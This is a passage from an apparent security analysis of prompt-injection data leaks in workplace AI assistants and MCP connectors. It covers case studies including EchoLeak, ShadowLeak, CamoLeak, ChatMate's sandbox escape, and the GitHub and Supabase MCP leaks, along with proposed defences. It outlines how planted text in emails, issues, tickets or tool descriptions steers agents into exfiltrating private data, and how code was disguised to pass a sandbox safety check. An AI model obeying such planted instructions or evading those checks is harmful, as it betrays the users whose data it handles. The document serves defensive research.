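- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, generally check the format of the input, and run the tool. Developers can add human approval, but it is not on by default.
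- LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's values. A person reviews the call only if the tool's author has programmed that step.
- The Stripe toolkit restricts the types of action and the scope of the access key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other details that the model supplies.

Developers can change these defaults, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products. He tested no live services and could not inspect Stripe's remote server, which might make further checks. He found that developers who rely on the defaults let the model decide both which action to take and whether that action is allowed.

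He proposes a program called ScopeGate to sit between the model and its tools. It makes five checks in order:

1. The operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on an approved list.
3. Any payment must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call must have a key that prevents the same action from happening twice.
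5. ScopeGate denies anything that has not passed every check, including calls that cause an error.

The operator writes the policy, and no model output may change it. Otherwise, an attacker who could steer the model could also add an account to the approved list.

To test the gap, Mellafe Zuvic used a simulated payment system and gave LangChain a prepared call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call, and ScopeGate blocked the same one. He then tried 48 disguised or malformed calls, including some with invisible characters in the account number, and ScopeGate blocked them all. An earlier version of ScopeGate had accepted an amount of "not a number", a special value for undefined results. This value never counts as greater than the ceiling, so the check for excessive amounts did not catch it.

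He also had another model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate over 40 rounds and told it why each call had failed. ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorised attempts. In a simulated payment scenario, Latam-GPT attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials and failed each time. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

ScopeGate unsurprisingly blocked the payouts, since it used ordinary code to compare an account number with a list. It is less certain how often such a gate would obstruct normal work. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but that result is statistically compatible with a false-denial rate of up to about 26%. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the program and the tests, and he acknowledges that the tests do not prove ScopeGate impossible to bypass.

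The method suits payments better than general office work. A company can keep a list of approved payout accounts, and a similar list of approved recipients would stop Copilot from sending the financial accounts to the false auditors. But a salesperson regularly writes to customers who aren't on any list. ScopeGate also checks only tool calls, so it would not have stopped EchoLeak, where the data left through an image in the answer. The five checks do not determine whether the text of an email to an approved recipient reveals the £310 minimum price for a desk.

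## Whether the flaw recurs across vendors

The comparisons so far have mostly used Microsoft's assistants, so the flaw could come from how Microsoft builds its products. Ravia suggested that scope violations might also appear in other chatbots and agents that retrieve data. By the end of 2026, researchers had reported leaks resembling EchoLeak in assistants from at least five other companies.

Similar leaks in different vendors' products are weak evidence of a shared flaw, because they can have different causes. Copilot revealed private data in both the layoff sketch and EchoLeak, but better sharing settings would not have stopped EchoLeak.

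### A test for a shared cause

Flaws in different products belong to the same class only if they have the same cause and different teams built the products independently. The proposed cause is that the same model receives both an outsider's text and data the outsider is not allowed to read, and nothing outside the model limits how the text affects what the model does with the data.

Four facts about each case help to test whether the flaw recurs across vendors: who could write the untrusted text, which private data the assistant could reach, how the data left, and what the vendor changed afterwards. The first two establish whether the conditions for the flaw were present. The route by which the data left may differ between products without affecting the result. The fix shows whether the vendor removed the cause or only blocked that route.

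| Product and attack | Untrusted text | Private data | Way out | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI (August 2024) | A post in a public channel | Messages in private channels | A link the user clicks | Slack issued a patch |
| GitLab Duo (May 2025) | Hidden text on a project page | Private source code | An image in the answer | GitLab stopped displaying images from outside sites |
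| Salesforce Agentforce, ForcedLeak (September 2025) | A public web form | Customer records | An image on an expired but trusted domain | Salesforce recovered the domain and blocked output to untrusted addresses |
| ChatGPT, ShadowLeak (September 2025) | An email | The user's Gmail account | A web request from OpenAI's servers | ChatGPT could no longer add data to an address |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, CamoLeak (October 2025) | A hidden comment on proposed code | Private code and passwords | A series of images | GitHub turned off images in the chat |
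| Google Gemini Enterprise, GeminiJack (December 2025) | A shared document, invitation or email | Mail, documents and calendar | An image in the answer | Google changed how the product retrieves data |
| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent (January 2026) | An email or file | Connected accounts | A series of prepared web addresses | OpenAI restricted which links ChatGPT opens |
| Superhuman AI (January 2026) | An email | Dozens of other emails | An image address that submits a form | Superhuman issued a fix |
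| GitHub Copilot in Codespaces, RoguePilot (February 2026) | Hidden text in a bug report | An access token for the code | A file the editor downloads automatically | Microsoft issued a patch |

These eight products are not fully independent. They come from six companies, since Salesforce owns Slack and Microsoft owns GitHub, and Microsoft's copilots use OpenAI's models. All eight depend on LLMs, so a general weakness in how LLMs process text would appear in every product, however carefully the teams worked. Recurrence can therefore rule out one team's mistake as the cause of the flaw, but it can't rule out the technology the products share.

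### Links and images

The Slack case came to light ten months before EchoLeak. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* explains that an attacker could post instructions in a public channel and obtain data from private channels they had never joined. In the example Willison (2024) discusses, Slack AI's answer includes a link that, if the user clicks it, sends the attacker an API key (a kind of password for software) from one of those channels. The attacker needs a Slack account, so the attack resembles the analyst's hostile planning file more than an email from a stranger.

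PromptArmor had finished testing by 14 August 2024, when Slack announced that its assistant could also search uploaded files. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, the researchers warned that hostile instructions could now also arrive in a file. If an employee uploaded a stranger's document, the stranger could then influence the assistant without the account that had previously been necessary.

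Anyone could submit text to Salesforce's Agentforce through the Web-to-Lead forms that companies put on their public websites to collect sales enquiries. The answers go into the customer database. Noma Security, a security company, put instructions in such a form. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent followed the hidden instructions along with the employee's request and put customer data into the address of an image. The image was on a domain that Salesforce had trusted but allowed to expire, so an outsider could take control of it.

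In an explanation quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Noma names three weaknesses: poor validation of the context, an overly permissive model and a way around the content security policy. Salesforce's repairs addressed the route by which data could leave. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September 2025 the company had recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. In its statement to Hackread, Salesforce describes those patches and calls prompt injection "a complex and evolving area", without claiming to have solved it.

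Superhuman's email assistant had a similar gap. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one hostile email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including legal and medical messages, to an attacker's Google Form. Willison explains that the content security policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, and a form can record data contained in a request's URL. The policy allowed the whole domain because Google owned it, although anyone can create a form there.

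Legit Security found the leaks in GitLab Duo and GitHub Copilot Chat, two assistants for programmers. In GitLab Duo, hidden text on a project page made the assistant put private source code into an image address. GitLab then stopped displaying such images from outside its own sites. GitHub Copilot Chat was harder to exploit because GitHub fetches outside images through its own relay, which accepts only addresses GitHub has signed in advance. The model therefore could not add a stolen password to an address. Legit instead prepared a signed address for each character, and Copilot loaded the images in the order that spelt out the secret. GitHub then turned off images in the chat entirely.

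Noma's attack on Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for workplace data, also used an image. Google responded by separating Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related product, and changing how both work with the systems that retrieve and index data. No other repair in the table is known to have changed what happens before the model writes its answer. Gemini Enterprise still reads both shared documents and private mail, so the repair doesn't show that Google separated the two inside the model's context.

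### Leaks that need no browser

ShadowLeak, an attack developed by the security company Radware, targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources to write a report. It worked when a user had connected Deep Research to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to collect personal details from the mailbox and open a web address that included those details. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser, so the user's employer could not see it on its own network or block it there.

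OpenAI then prevented ChatGPT from adding data to an address. Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, supplied a complete address for each character and had ChatGPT open them in order. If a secret uses 36 letters and digits, each request reveals

log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits

and a 20-character password takes 20 requests. OpenAI's second repair restricted which links from an email ChatGPT would open at all. One version of ZombieAgent also saved instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, as CoSnitch did in Copilot.

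CamoLeak and ZombieAgent bypassed two companies' defences in the same way. Each vendor had stopped the model from writing a new URL containing private data, but the model could still choose among existing URLs, and its choices encoded the data.

RoguePilot, found by Orca Security, fits the test less neatly. When a developer opened a Codespace, a ready-made programming environment on GitHub's servers, from a bug report, Copilot received the report's text as its first prompt, including instructions hidden from the developer. Copilot then fetched an access token from the environment and put it in the address of a file that the code editor downloads automatically. The token was not in the model's context when the attack began, but Copilot's tools could reach it. Copilot also received the bug report as the user's request, as in the attacks that use a prompt in a link, so separating instructions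 from retrieved data would not have helped.

Despite these differences, every case in the table meets the test for a shared cause. In each one, someone who was not allowed to read the private data could write text that changed where the data went. An ordinary file-permission error would not explain any of them, because the user was entitled to read everything the assistant retrieved.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot after EchoLeak

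Repeated leaks from one vendor are a different kind of evidence because they show what happens after a repair. Microsoft finished repairing EchoLeak in May 2025. By December 2026, researchers had described at least seven more ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot or its agent Cowork.

Several attacks used features that Microsoft had added to make Copilot more useful. In late 2025 Johann Rehberger noticed that Copilot could display web pages it had written. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on his blog Embrace The Red, recounts that Copilot removed image tags from such a page, which were the most obvious way to send requests to outside servers. But a style sheet, which controls a page's appearance, could still send one by loading a background image. The page initially appeared as code, so the user would also have had to switch to the preview.

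Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks, could email the user's own inbox without approval. The user is allowed to read her own data, but Willison (2026) explains that the emails could contain outside images, which loaded when she opened them. OneDrive can also create download links that need no further sign-in, so an attacker who obtained one short link could download a whole file. A rule that counted only the amount of text leaving Copilot would greatly underestimate the leak.

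SearchLeak followed in June 2026, using a prompt in a link and a relay through Bing. ChatMate and ReLeak then reached the parts of Copilot that run code and process files.

### ChatMate

Copilot includes a code interpreter, which lets it write and run Python programs, for example to make a chart that a user asks for. The interpreter runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network access.

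Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, describes how Rubrik Zero Labs turned a hostile document into control of a user's Copilot session:

1. A user asks Copilot about the document, which contains hidden instructions to run code.
2. A safety check rejects code that appears to explore the sandbox. The researchers disguised their code as a harmless performance test, so the check usually let it run.
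3. The code exploits flaws in the sandbox to gain administrator rights inside it, and then to escape to the machine that hosts it.
4. From there, the attacker can send Copilot a prompt, read its complete answer and choose the next prompt.

Lahav calls the result "remote prompt execution". An email like EchoLeak's has to specify in advance what the model should look for, whereas the ChatMate attacker could first ask what the user was working on and then request the relevant files. Reprompt had also sent follow-up instructions based on earlier answers, but it used Copilot Personal's ordinary ability to fetch web pages, while ChatMate had to create a connection that the sandbox was meant to prevent.

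The sandbox escape is a conventional vulnerability. It would matter even if LLMs followed only their users' instructions, because a malicious user could attack the host machine. But an outsider with no account needed the document to make someone else's Copilot run the code. A secure sandbox would have stopped the attack, but the document could still have steered the assistant.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026 Cato AI Labs, the renamed research team behind EchoLeak, disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Like EchoLeak, each began with an outsider's email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question.

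Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, describes three ways out:

- **An image relayed by Bing.** The data left in an image address through Bing, much as in SearchLeak, but the victim no longer had to click a link.
- **Background processing of saved files.** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, and Microsoft's servers sent out private data while processing it in OneDrive or SharePoint. In tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file.
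- **The code interpreter.** The researchers broke the sandbox's network isolation and sent data out directly. Microsoft's documentation had promised that such sandboxes allowed no network traffic in either direction.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft released the fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, so each took between 28 and 109 days. The researchers directed AI agents that helped find the flaws by generating tests, examining Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempt. With such agents, finding new exits could take much less effort for both defenders and attackers.

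The relay through Bing is the most informative of the three. Cato reported it some weeks after Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak, so the repair evidently had not closed every relay of this kind. The two interpreter attacks are weaker evidence of failed repairs, because Lahav published ChatMate in the same weeks that Cato was reporting its findings.

The evidence for ReLeak is still new. In *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI classed the news as credible but not yet independently confirmed. The interpreter is also available to custom agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw in those agents.

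### An unrepaired cause or a series of bugs

One could regard these attacks as separate mistakes that engineers know how to correct: an expired domain, a careless list of trusted servers, a weak sandbox. Even Willison, who emphasises the general pattern, called the content security policy rule the "root cause" of the Superhuman leak. Blocking a route for data leaks can also guarantee that attackers can't use it. After GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat, no wording could make the chat leak data through an image, although users could no longer see images there.

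The opposite view is that the repairs left the cause in place, so attackers could use each new route for taking data out as soon as someone found it. RBC-Ukraine's *Помилка Microsoft змусила Copilot довіряти хакерам*, drawing on Ars Technica, reports that experts expect attackers to keep finding ways around such barriers. Brave, which makes a web browser, found similar flaws in other companies' products with AI agents. Willison quotes its security team calling indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge" for the whole category. Brave competes with those products, but Google also lists data theft through prompt injection among the "known issues" it is working to fix in Antigravity, its own programming tool.

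Both views are partly right because a leak requires two conditions. If S means that an outsider's text can steer the use of private data, and E₁ to Eₙ mean that particular exits are open, then

leak is possible = S and (E₁ or E₂ or … or Eₙ)

A vendor can stop leaks by making S false or by closing every exit. Closing one exit helps only if the others are already closed. Suppose each exit independently has a 5% chance of containing a gap that an attacker can find. The chance of at least one gap is

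1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about 40% for ten exits and 64% for twenty. The 5% is invented, and gaps in real products are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows why adding features can undo the benefit of careful repairs. Copilot gained page previews, messages to the user's inbox and automatically created files, and each provided a new exit.

The shared cause also explains how ordinary web services became part of an attack, which a list of separate bugs does not. Bing's image service and Google Forms accept data in a web address, which is not dangerous in itself. It became dangerous when an outsider could make an assistant put someone else's private data there. Attacks on products from six companies depend on this same ability, so treating scope violations as a class seems justified, even though the best immediate repair for a particular product may be to block one route by which data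 leaves.

### How researchers choose their targets

The table is not a random sample of workplace assistants. Researchers tend to try techniques that have worked before, and journalists rarely report that an assistant resisted an attack. The discoveries are also less independent than the products. Noma, Legit Security and Radware each found two of the leaks in the table. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that the team that had found EchoLeak discovered ReLeak while looking for ways to extend it. Most of these companies also sell protection against such attacks.

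A single working attack shows that a product had the flaw, however many attempts failed first. The attacks therefore support the claim that independently built assistants can share it. Because of how they were selected, they cannot show what proportion of assistants have it, how often an attack succeeds or whether the problem is getting worse. More leaks came to light in 2026 than in 2024, but companies had also deployed more copilots and researchers had more reason to examine them.

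The demonstrations also differ in how much the victim had to do. In the Slack AI attack, the user had to ask about the right subject and click a link. In the attack on Copilot's page preview, the user had to change the view. EchoLeak and ReLeak required only an ordinary question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. Counting them as equal successes would exaggerate the danger of the attacks that require more from the victim.

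The risk would be easier to judge if researchers published more of their failed attacks. The public challenge in which about 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant is a rare published example. It suggests that some assistants now resist a large number of amateur attacks, although the participants may not have been as persistent or well equipped as a team like Cato's.

### Evidence of real attacks

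None of the leaks described here has a publicly confirmed victim. Microsoft and Aim knew of no EchoLeak victims, and Varonis saw no sign of misuse of CoSnitch. As of 3 December 2026, Cato knew of no customers harmed by ReLeak and no real-world attacks using it.

Official vulnerability records agree but add little. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists Microsoft's status for the flaw Rehberger presented at DEF CON as "Not Exploited". It also describes attack code as "unproven", although Rehberger presented his attack there. Its statistical forecast of a 0.6% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days does not cover the period before Microsoft repaired the flaw.

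GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) covers another prompt injection flaw in Copilot. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation as of 16 March 2026, three days after the record's publication. The record changed in June but still carried the March assessment, so it would not necessarily include an attack that a company discovered months later.

Real attacks could also be hard to notice. Nexo Causal suggests comparing four kinds of evidence: outside emails received during the period, answers containing image addresses, browser requests to outside domains, and records of Copilot's searches. If a hostile email, an employee's question and an outgoing request line up in time, investigators can reconstruct the leak.

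This would work best for a simple image attack. With a relay through Bing, the browser contacts a familiar Microsoft service, and Microsoft's servers send the request to the attacker. ShadowLeak left no outgoing request on the employer's network. In ReLeak's file attack, the data left minutes after the conversation, so an investigator who checked only the moment of the answer would miss it. In these cases the vendor has the most important records, and customers have to rely largely on its statement that nobody misused the flaw.

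Criminals may also have little need for these techniques while ordinary phishing works. The lack of known victims is therefore some evidence that large-scale theft through copilots has not occurred, but weak evidence against small, targeted attacks.

### Findings that would count against a general class

The most useful test would deliberately leave a way for data to get out. A vendor could build a test version of its copilot that loads images from a server the vendor controls, fill a mailbox with invented secrets, and invite skilled attackers to send emails to it. If the secrets stayed private, a blocked route out could not be the reason. Testers would also need to confirm that the copilot retrieved the emails and could still use them to answer legitimate questions, because a copilot that ignored all outside mail would pass without solving the problem.

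If attackers failed in 3,000 independent attempts, the result would still be statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.1% per attempt. Real attackers learn from each failure, so their attempts would not be independent, and testers would have to let them adapt. Similar results from several vendors would be strong evidence that the steering in the cases above came from weak models or poor engineering rather than from a general difficulty in combining outside text with private data.

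The case for a shared cause would also be weaker if leaks continued after testers replaced the hostile text with harmless text, because those leaks would belong with permission errors and ordinary model mistakes. If every affected product used the same faulty component, developers could repair that component, and a broader category would be unnecessary. The cases so far make a shared faulty component unlikely, since ChatGPT and Gemini Enterprise run on models from different companies and retrieve data through different systems.

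## Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector links an assistant to an outside service. In the ShadowLeak attack, ChatGPT could leak a user's mail only because the user had connected it to Gmail. Each added connector brings in new data, text from new authors and sometimes a new way for data to leave, and the company that built the assistant may never have tested that combination of connectors.

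Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

### How a tool call works

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the assistant, and a server is a program that offers it tools. Suppose an employee has connected a calendar server and asks when she is next meeting the benefits adviser:

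1. The host asks the server for a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the format of the input. The host puts the list in the model's context.
2. The model reads the question and the descriptions, and writes a call to the calendar's search tool with the adviser's name as input.
3. The host sends the call to the server, which searches the calendar using the access the employee has granted.
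4. The server returns the matching events, and the host adds them to the context. The model then answers or makes another call.

An outsider's text can enter at step 4, because anyone can send the employee an invitation with a description. If the model then makes another call, that text can affect which tool it uses and what data it passes to the tool.

Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) makes the host responsible for interactions between servers. But one server's data can still reach another without either having access to the other, because the host puts every server's results in the same context and the model can copy anything it finds there into its next call.

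### Two servers that are safe alone

Suppose the employee connects a server that can only read her private documents, and another that fetches public web pages.

| | Text from outsiders | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document server | No | Yes | No |
| Web server | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Together they have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. A web page with planted instructions could make the model open a document and then fetch an address containing its text. Both servers would be working as designed. (The web server is not perfectly safe alone either, because the employee's own questions could leak through it.)

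A company that approves ten servers one at a time makes ten decisions, but those servers form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, any of which might complete the trifecta.

A March 2026 post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a calendar server with a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The attack text was planted in the description of a calendar event. The maintainers point out that an agent with unrestricted ability to run code is exposed to such an attack whether or not the tool came through MCP. MCP makes it easy to combine tools from several servers, and users routinely do so, which means the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any one server.

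### The GitHub demonstration

A single server can also supply all three parts if it handles data with different read permissions. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this on GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores code in projects called repositories. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue, but only people with permission can read a private one.

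The researchers set up an account with a simple game in a public repository and personal information in several private ones. They planted instructions in an issue on the game and asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed details of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

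The agent acted with the user's authority. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server could reach private information because it worked through the user's account. The user was allowed to read the private repositories and to open a pull request in the public one, so GitHub had no reason to refuse either action. But before the agent wrote to the public repository, nothing checked whether that repository's readers were allowed to see what the agent had just read.

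By default, the desktop application asked the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even an attentive user would have had to recognise that the text of the pull request came from a private repository.

Invariant Labs says the server's code is not at fault and GitHub alone cannot fix the problem. That is true when data passes through several companies' servers, but it seems too strong for this attack. GitHub's server handled both the private reads and the public write, so it could have refused the write or asked for separate confirmation.

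Invariant Labs, which sells software that enforces such rules, proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop a developer from legitimately asking the agent to reuse code from her private library in a public project. The company's test used a model from May 2025, and commercial models have since become better at resisting planted instructions.

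### The Supabase case

The one-repository rule depends on a boundary between projects, but untrusted text and private data may be in the same project. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discusses an example from the security company General Analysis. Supabase provides databases with row-level security, rules that determine which rows of a table each user may read. A company can use these rules to let customers see only their own support tickets.

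In the example, a developer asks Cursor, a programming assistant, to list the latest tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server, which uses an account called `service_role` that is exempt from row-level security. A customer has planted instructions in one ticket. The assistant follows them, reads a private table of access tokens for other services, and adds the table's contents to the ticket as a new message, which the customer can read.

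Here the assistant's account had more access than the task required. An account limited to the ticket tables could not have read the tokens. There was also no check on the write that put the tokens where the customer could see them. Restricting access is only a partial fix, because a developer who sometimes needs the token table would have to grant access to it, and then only a check on the write would protect the tokens.

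Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, but says the server had higher privileges in this case. The disagreement is mainly about wording, because the database enforced its rules but they did not restrict the account the server was using. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

Willison and Bista discussed a rule of lowering an LLM's privileges to those of the author of the text it reads. This rule would be easier to apply here than in EchoLeak, because a support customer often has an account in the database. If the assistant switched to that customer's account after reading the ticket, row-level security would hide the token table. It would also hide the other customers' tickets, so the assistant could not finish the list the developer asked for.

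Willison notes that making the server read-only would close this exfiltration path, because the assistant could no longer write to the ticket. Supabase still regards prompt injection as the main concern in that mode. A read-only database server resembles the document server above, and adding a web server would open another exfiltration path. Limiting the server to one Supabase project would not help if that project contains both the tickets and the tokens.

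Supabase had also tried classifiers and had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions in the results. It reports that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and it now advises developers not to connect agents to real customer data. That advice suits a programmer who can build an application with test data, but a workplace copilot is of little use without the company's real data.

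### What OAuth scopes limit

Users commonly give connectors access through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. The service issues the application a token, whose scopes define what the application may do, such as read mail or change a calendar. These scopes differ from the "scope" in "scope violation", because an attack can misuse private data while every request stays within the token's scopes.

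When a request arrives, the service checks whether the token allows that action on that resource. It does not check where the content of the request came from. Suppose a token lets an agent read and write 20 repositories:

permissions = 20 reads + 20 writes = 40

routes from one repository to a different one = 20 × 19 = 380

The token can grant or withhold any of the 40 permissions, but it has no setting for any of the 380 routes between repositories. Some routes are harmless, such as copying from a public repository to a private one, while copying from a private repository to a public one may leak data. Scopes also cannot specify that the agent may include a stranger's issue in a summary but must not let it determine which repository to open next.

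Narrow scopes are still useful. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the GitHub leak, and a more limited account would have prevented the Supabase one. But narrow scopes don't help when the user's task needs both sources. In the example with documents and web pages, the web server may not need a token, because the pages are public. OAuth could prevent the leak only by denying the agent access to the documents.

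Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that a typical deployment may include several MCP servers, several authorization servers and further services behind them. The mail system's authorization server receives no information about what the agent later sends to the web server, so it cannot determine whether that transfer is permissible.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a "confused deputy problem", but it concerns a different attack. Some MCP servers are proxies that sign in to an outside service on behalf of many client applications. The outside service may treat them all as one application, the proxy, and skip its consent page if the user has approved the proxy before. An attacker who registers a client with the proxy can then try to obtain access that the user never meant to give that client. The proxy can prevent this by asking the user for consent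 separately for each client. The attack does not involve a language model, and separate consent would not have prevented the GitHub or Supabase cases, where the user had knowingly connected the right application.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

In both cases, legitimate servers passed on a stranger's text. A malicious server can attack before the model calls any tool, because its tool descriptions are already in the context. In this attack, called tool poisoning, the server's developer adds instructions to a description, and the model may follow them even while using another server's tools.

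Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) confirmed in *Confused ChatGPT* that a tool's description could influence the later behaviour of GPT 5.5 Thinking. Descriptions are easier to inspect than emails, since a reviewer can read them before anyone connects the server. But the developer runs the server and may change the descriptions after the review.

### One app acting through another

Wang and colleagues mainly study ChatGPT Apps, a system that lets outside developers offer services inside ChatGPT. Each app consists of an MCP server and, usually, a small visual interface. OpenAI's catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 in early May 2026, with 369 added in March. Once a user connects an app, ChatGPT can call it in any chat where it seems relevant, even if the user doesn't name it.

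All the apps in a chat share one context. An app can also post a message into that context through OpenAI's function for follow-up requests, for example to have ChatGPT summarise the itinerary so far. The researchers found this function in 75 of the 888 apps and judged the uses they checked by hand to be harmless.

The researchers call their attack cross-app context poisoning. A user planning a trip to Tokyo asks a malicious app for sights to visit. The app returns a genuine list, but also posts a false message that the user is going to Osaka and will need hotels there. The message stays in the context, so when the user later asks for hotels, ChatGPT calls a legitimate booking app and searches in Osaka. The malicious app cannot call the booking app, but ChatGPT can, so the researchers describe ChatGPT as a confused deputy. The user is likely to blame the booking app or assume that the model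 made a mistake.

In a more aggressive version, the posted message tells ChatGPT to call the booking app immediately, before the user has asked for a hotel. The user is more likely to notice this, but it could do more harm with an app that makes purchases.

The researchers also found two undocumented settings for the function. One gives the message the same priority as OpenAI's own system instructions, and the other hides it from the user. They found no outside app using either setting, and the attack works without them. They reported the settings to OpenAI in March 2026, and both still worked in May.

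Both versions succeeded on all six ChatGPT models tested, from o3 to GPT 5.5 Thinking, although GPT 5.2 Thinking needed different wording because it treated the app's message as the user's. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran several chats per model but did not report a success rate. They also wrote both apps themselves, and the booking app had only one tool. They never submitted the malicious app to OpenAI's review, but they argue that it could pass by fetching its hostile text from its own server after approval.

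Wang and colleagues blame the shared context, not the follow-up function, and argue that if the function were removed, attackers could use ordinary tool results to the same effect. Their tests only partly support this. When they put instructions in tool results for GPT 5.5 Thinking, ChatGPT removed one kind of result before it reached the model, and every attempt with the other kind failed. Instructions in follow-up messages and tool descriptions did work. OpenAI may therefore have reduced the risk from ordinary results while leaving more direct routes open.

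The Osaka search is not a scope violation under the stricter definition, because it misused no private data. It would become one if the posted message made ChatGPT send the user's booking confirmation to the malicious app's developer. Wang and colleagues expect such leaks to be possible because the model has already read every app's results, but they did not test one.

As an interim measure, they suggest asking the user to confirm when one app has just added to the context and ChatGPT is about to call a different one. Such checks between apps are rare. The confirmations would often interrupt normal conversations, because planning a trip means moving between apps. The user would also have to spot the word "Osaka" in the request.

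### Changes to the protocol in 2026

The Model Context Protocol project released a new version of its specification on 28 July 2026. The changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists many changes to connections and sign-in, but no general control over how data from one server may affect or reach another. The table includes earlier features and open proposals that could be relevant to the problem.

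| Feature | Status | Bearing on flows between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks on who issued a sign-in | In the July version | None, as they protect the sign-in itself |
| Tool names in request headers | In the July version | None, as a gateway judges each call separately |
| Option for a server to request context from all servers | Deprecated | Its removal will close one route |
| Hints describing each tool | In use since March 2025 | A host can base rules on them |
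| Trust and sensitivity annotations | Draft in April 2026 | Would mark data and keep the marks as it moves |
| Interceptors | Draft | Could give a company a place to enforce its own rules |

The deprecated option comes closest to the problem. It was part of sampling, a feature that lets a server have the host's model generate text, and it allowed that server to request context from every connected server. The option has not been fully removed, and removing it will not stop a model from copying private data into an ordinary tool call.

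The protocol also no longer keeps a session between a host and a server, which may make some checks harder. Each request has to carry everything needed to process it. If a server needs to connect several calls, the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post recommends issuing a handle, a short reference that the model sees and passes to later tools. GitHub's server could still keep its own record of private reads, but it could not rely on the protocol to link them to a later public write. If the model passes the handle, text from another server could influence when it does so.

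MCP's existing tool hints let a server indicate whether a tool is read-only, can destroy data, is safe to call repeatedly, or interacts with the outside world. A tool without hints is treated as potentially destructive and open to the outside world. A host could use these hints to block tools that interact with the outside world once a session has read private data. But a server has no hint for marking a tool that returns private data, and the outside-world hint does not distinguish between receiving text from a stranger and sending data to one.

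A proposal from staff at GitHub and OpenAI would add trust and sensitivity annotations to the results themselves. Servers could mark a result as private or as coming from outside, and the marks would persist as the data moved through later calls, according to a summary in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, a related proposal. The *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed the annotations proposal as a draft on 20 April 2026, and the group discussing it can only make recommendations.

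The marks would be only as reliable as the server that supplied them. A malicious server could label hostile text as trustworthy, so under the specification, hosts should not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. Marks would be more useful in the GitHub case because GitHub's server isn't malicious and can identify private repositories. With accurate marks, the host could have blocked the pull request, provided that it treated the marks as binding.

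The interceptor proposal would standardise how a company inserts its own code between hosts and servers. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, reports that the proposal dates from November 2025 and is still a draft, although some companies already run systems built on the same pattern. An interceptor that handles traffic to every server could enforce a rule about combinations, but the company using it would have to write the rule.

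### What the usage figures leave out

Forkast counts more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and cites a survey in which 41% of software organisations were using MCP in limited or broad production. It also reports 97 million downloads a month, far below Anthropic's figure of 400 million, perhaps because the lower figure covers only two programming languages or uses older data. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since automated systems may download the same software many times a day.

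None of these figures shows how many sessions combine an outsider's text, private data and a way to send data out. The maintainers' March post offers a little evidence on precautions, reporting that about 17% of users of GitHub's server had turned on its read-only mode and that no MCP client showed a tool's hints when asking the user to approve a call. Hosts could measure how often the combination occurs, because they have access to which tools each session has loaded and which ones the model has called.

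## How vulnerability programs classify, score and reward these leaks

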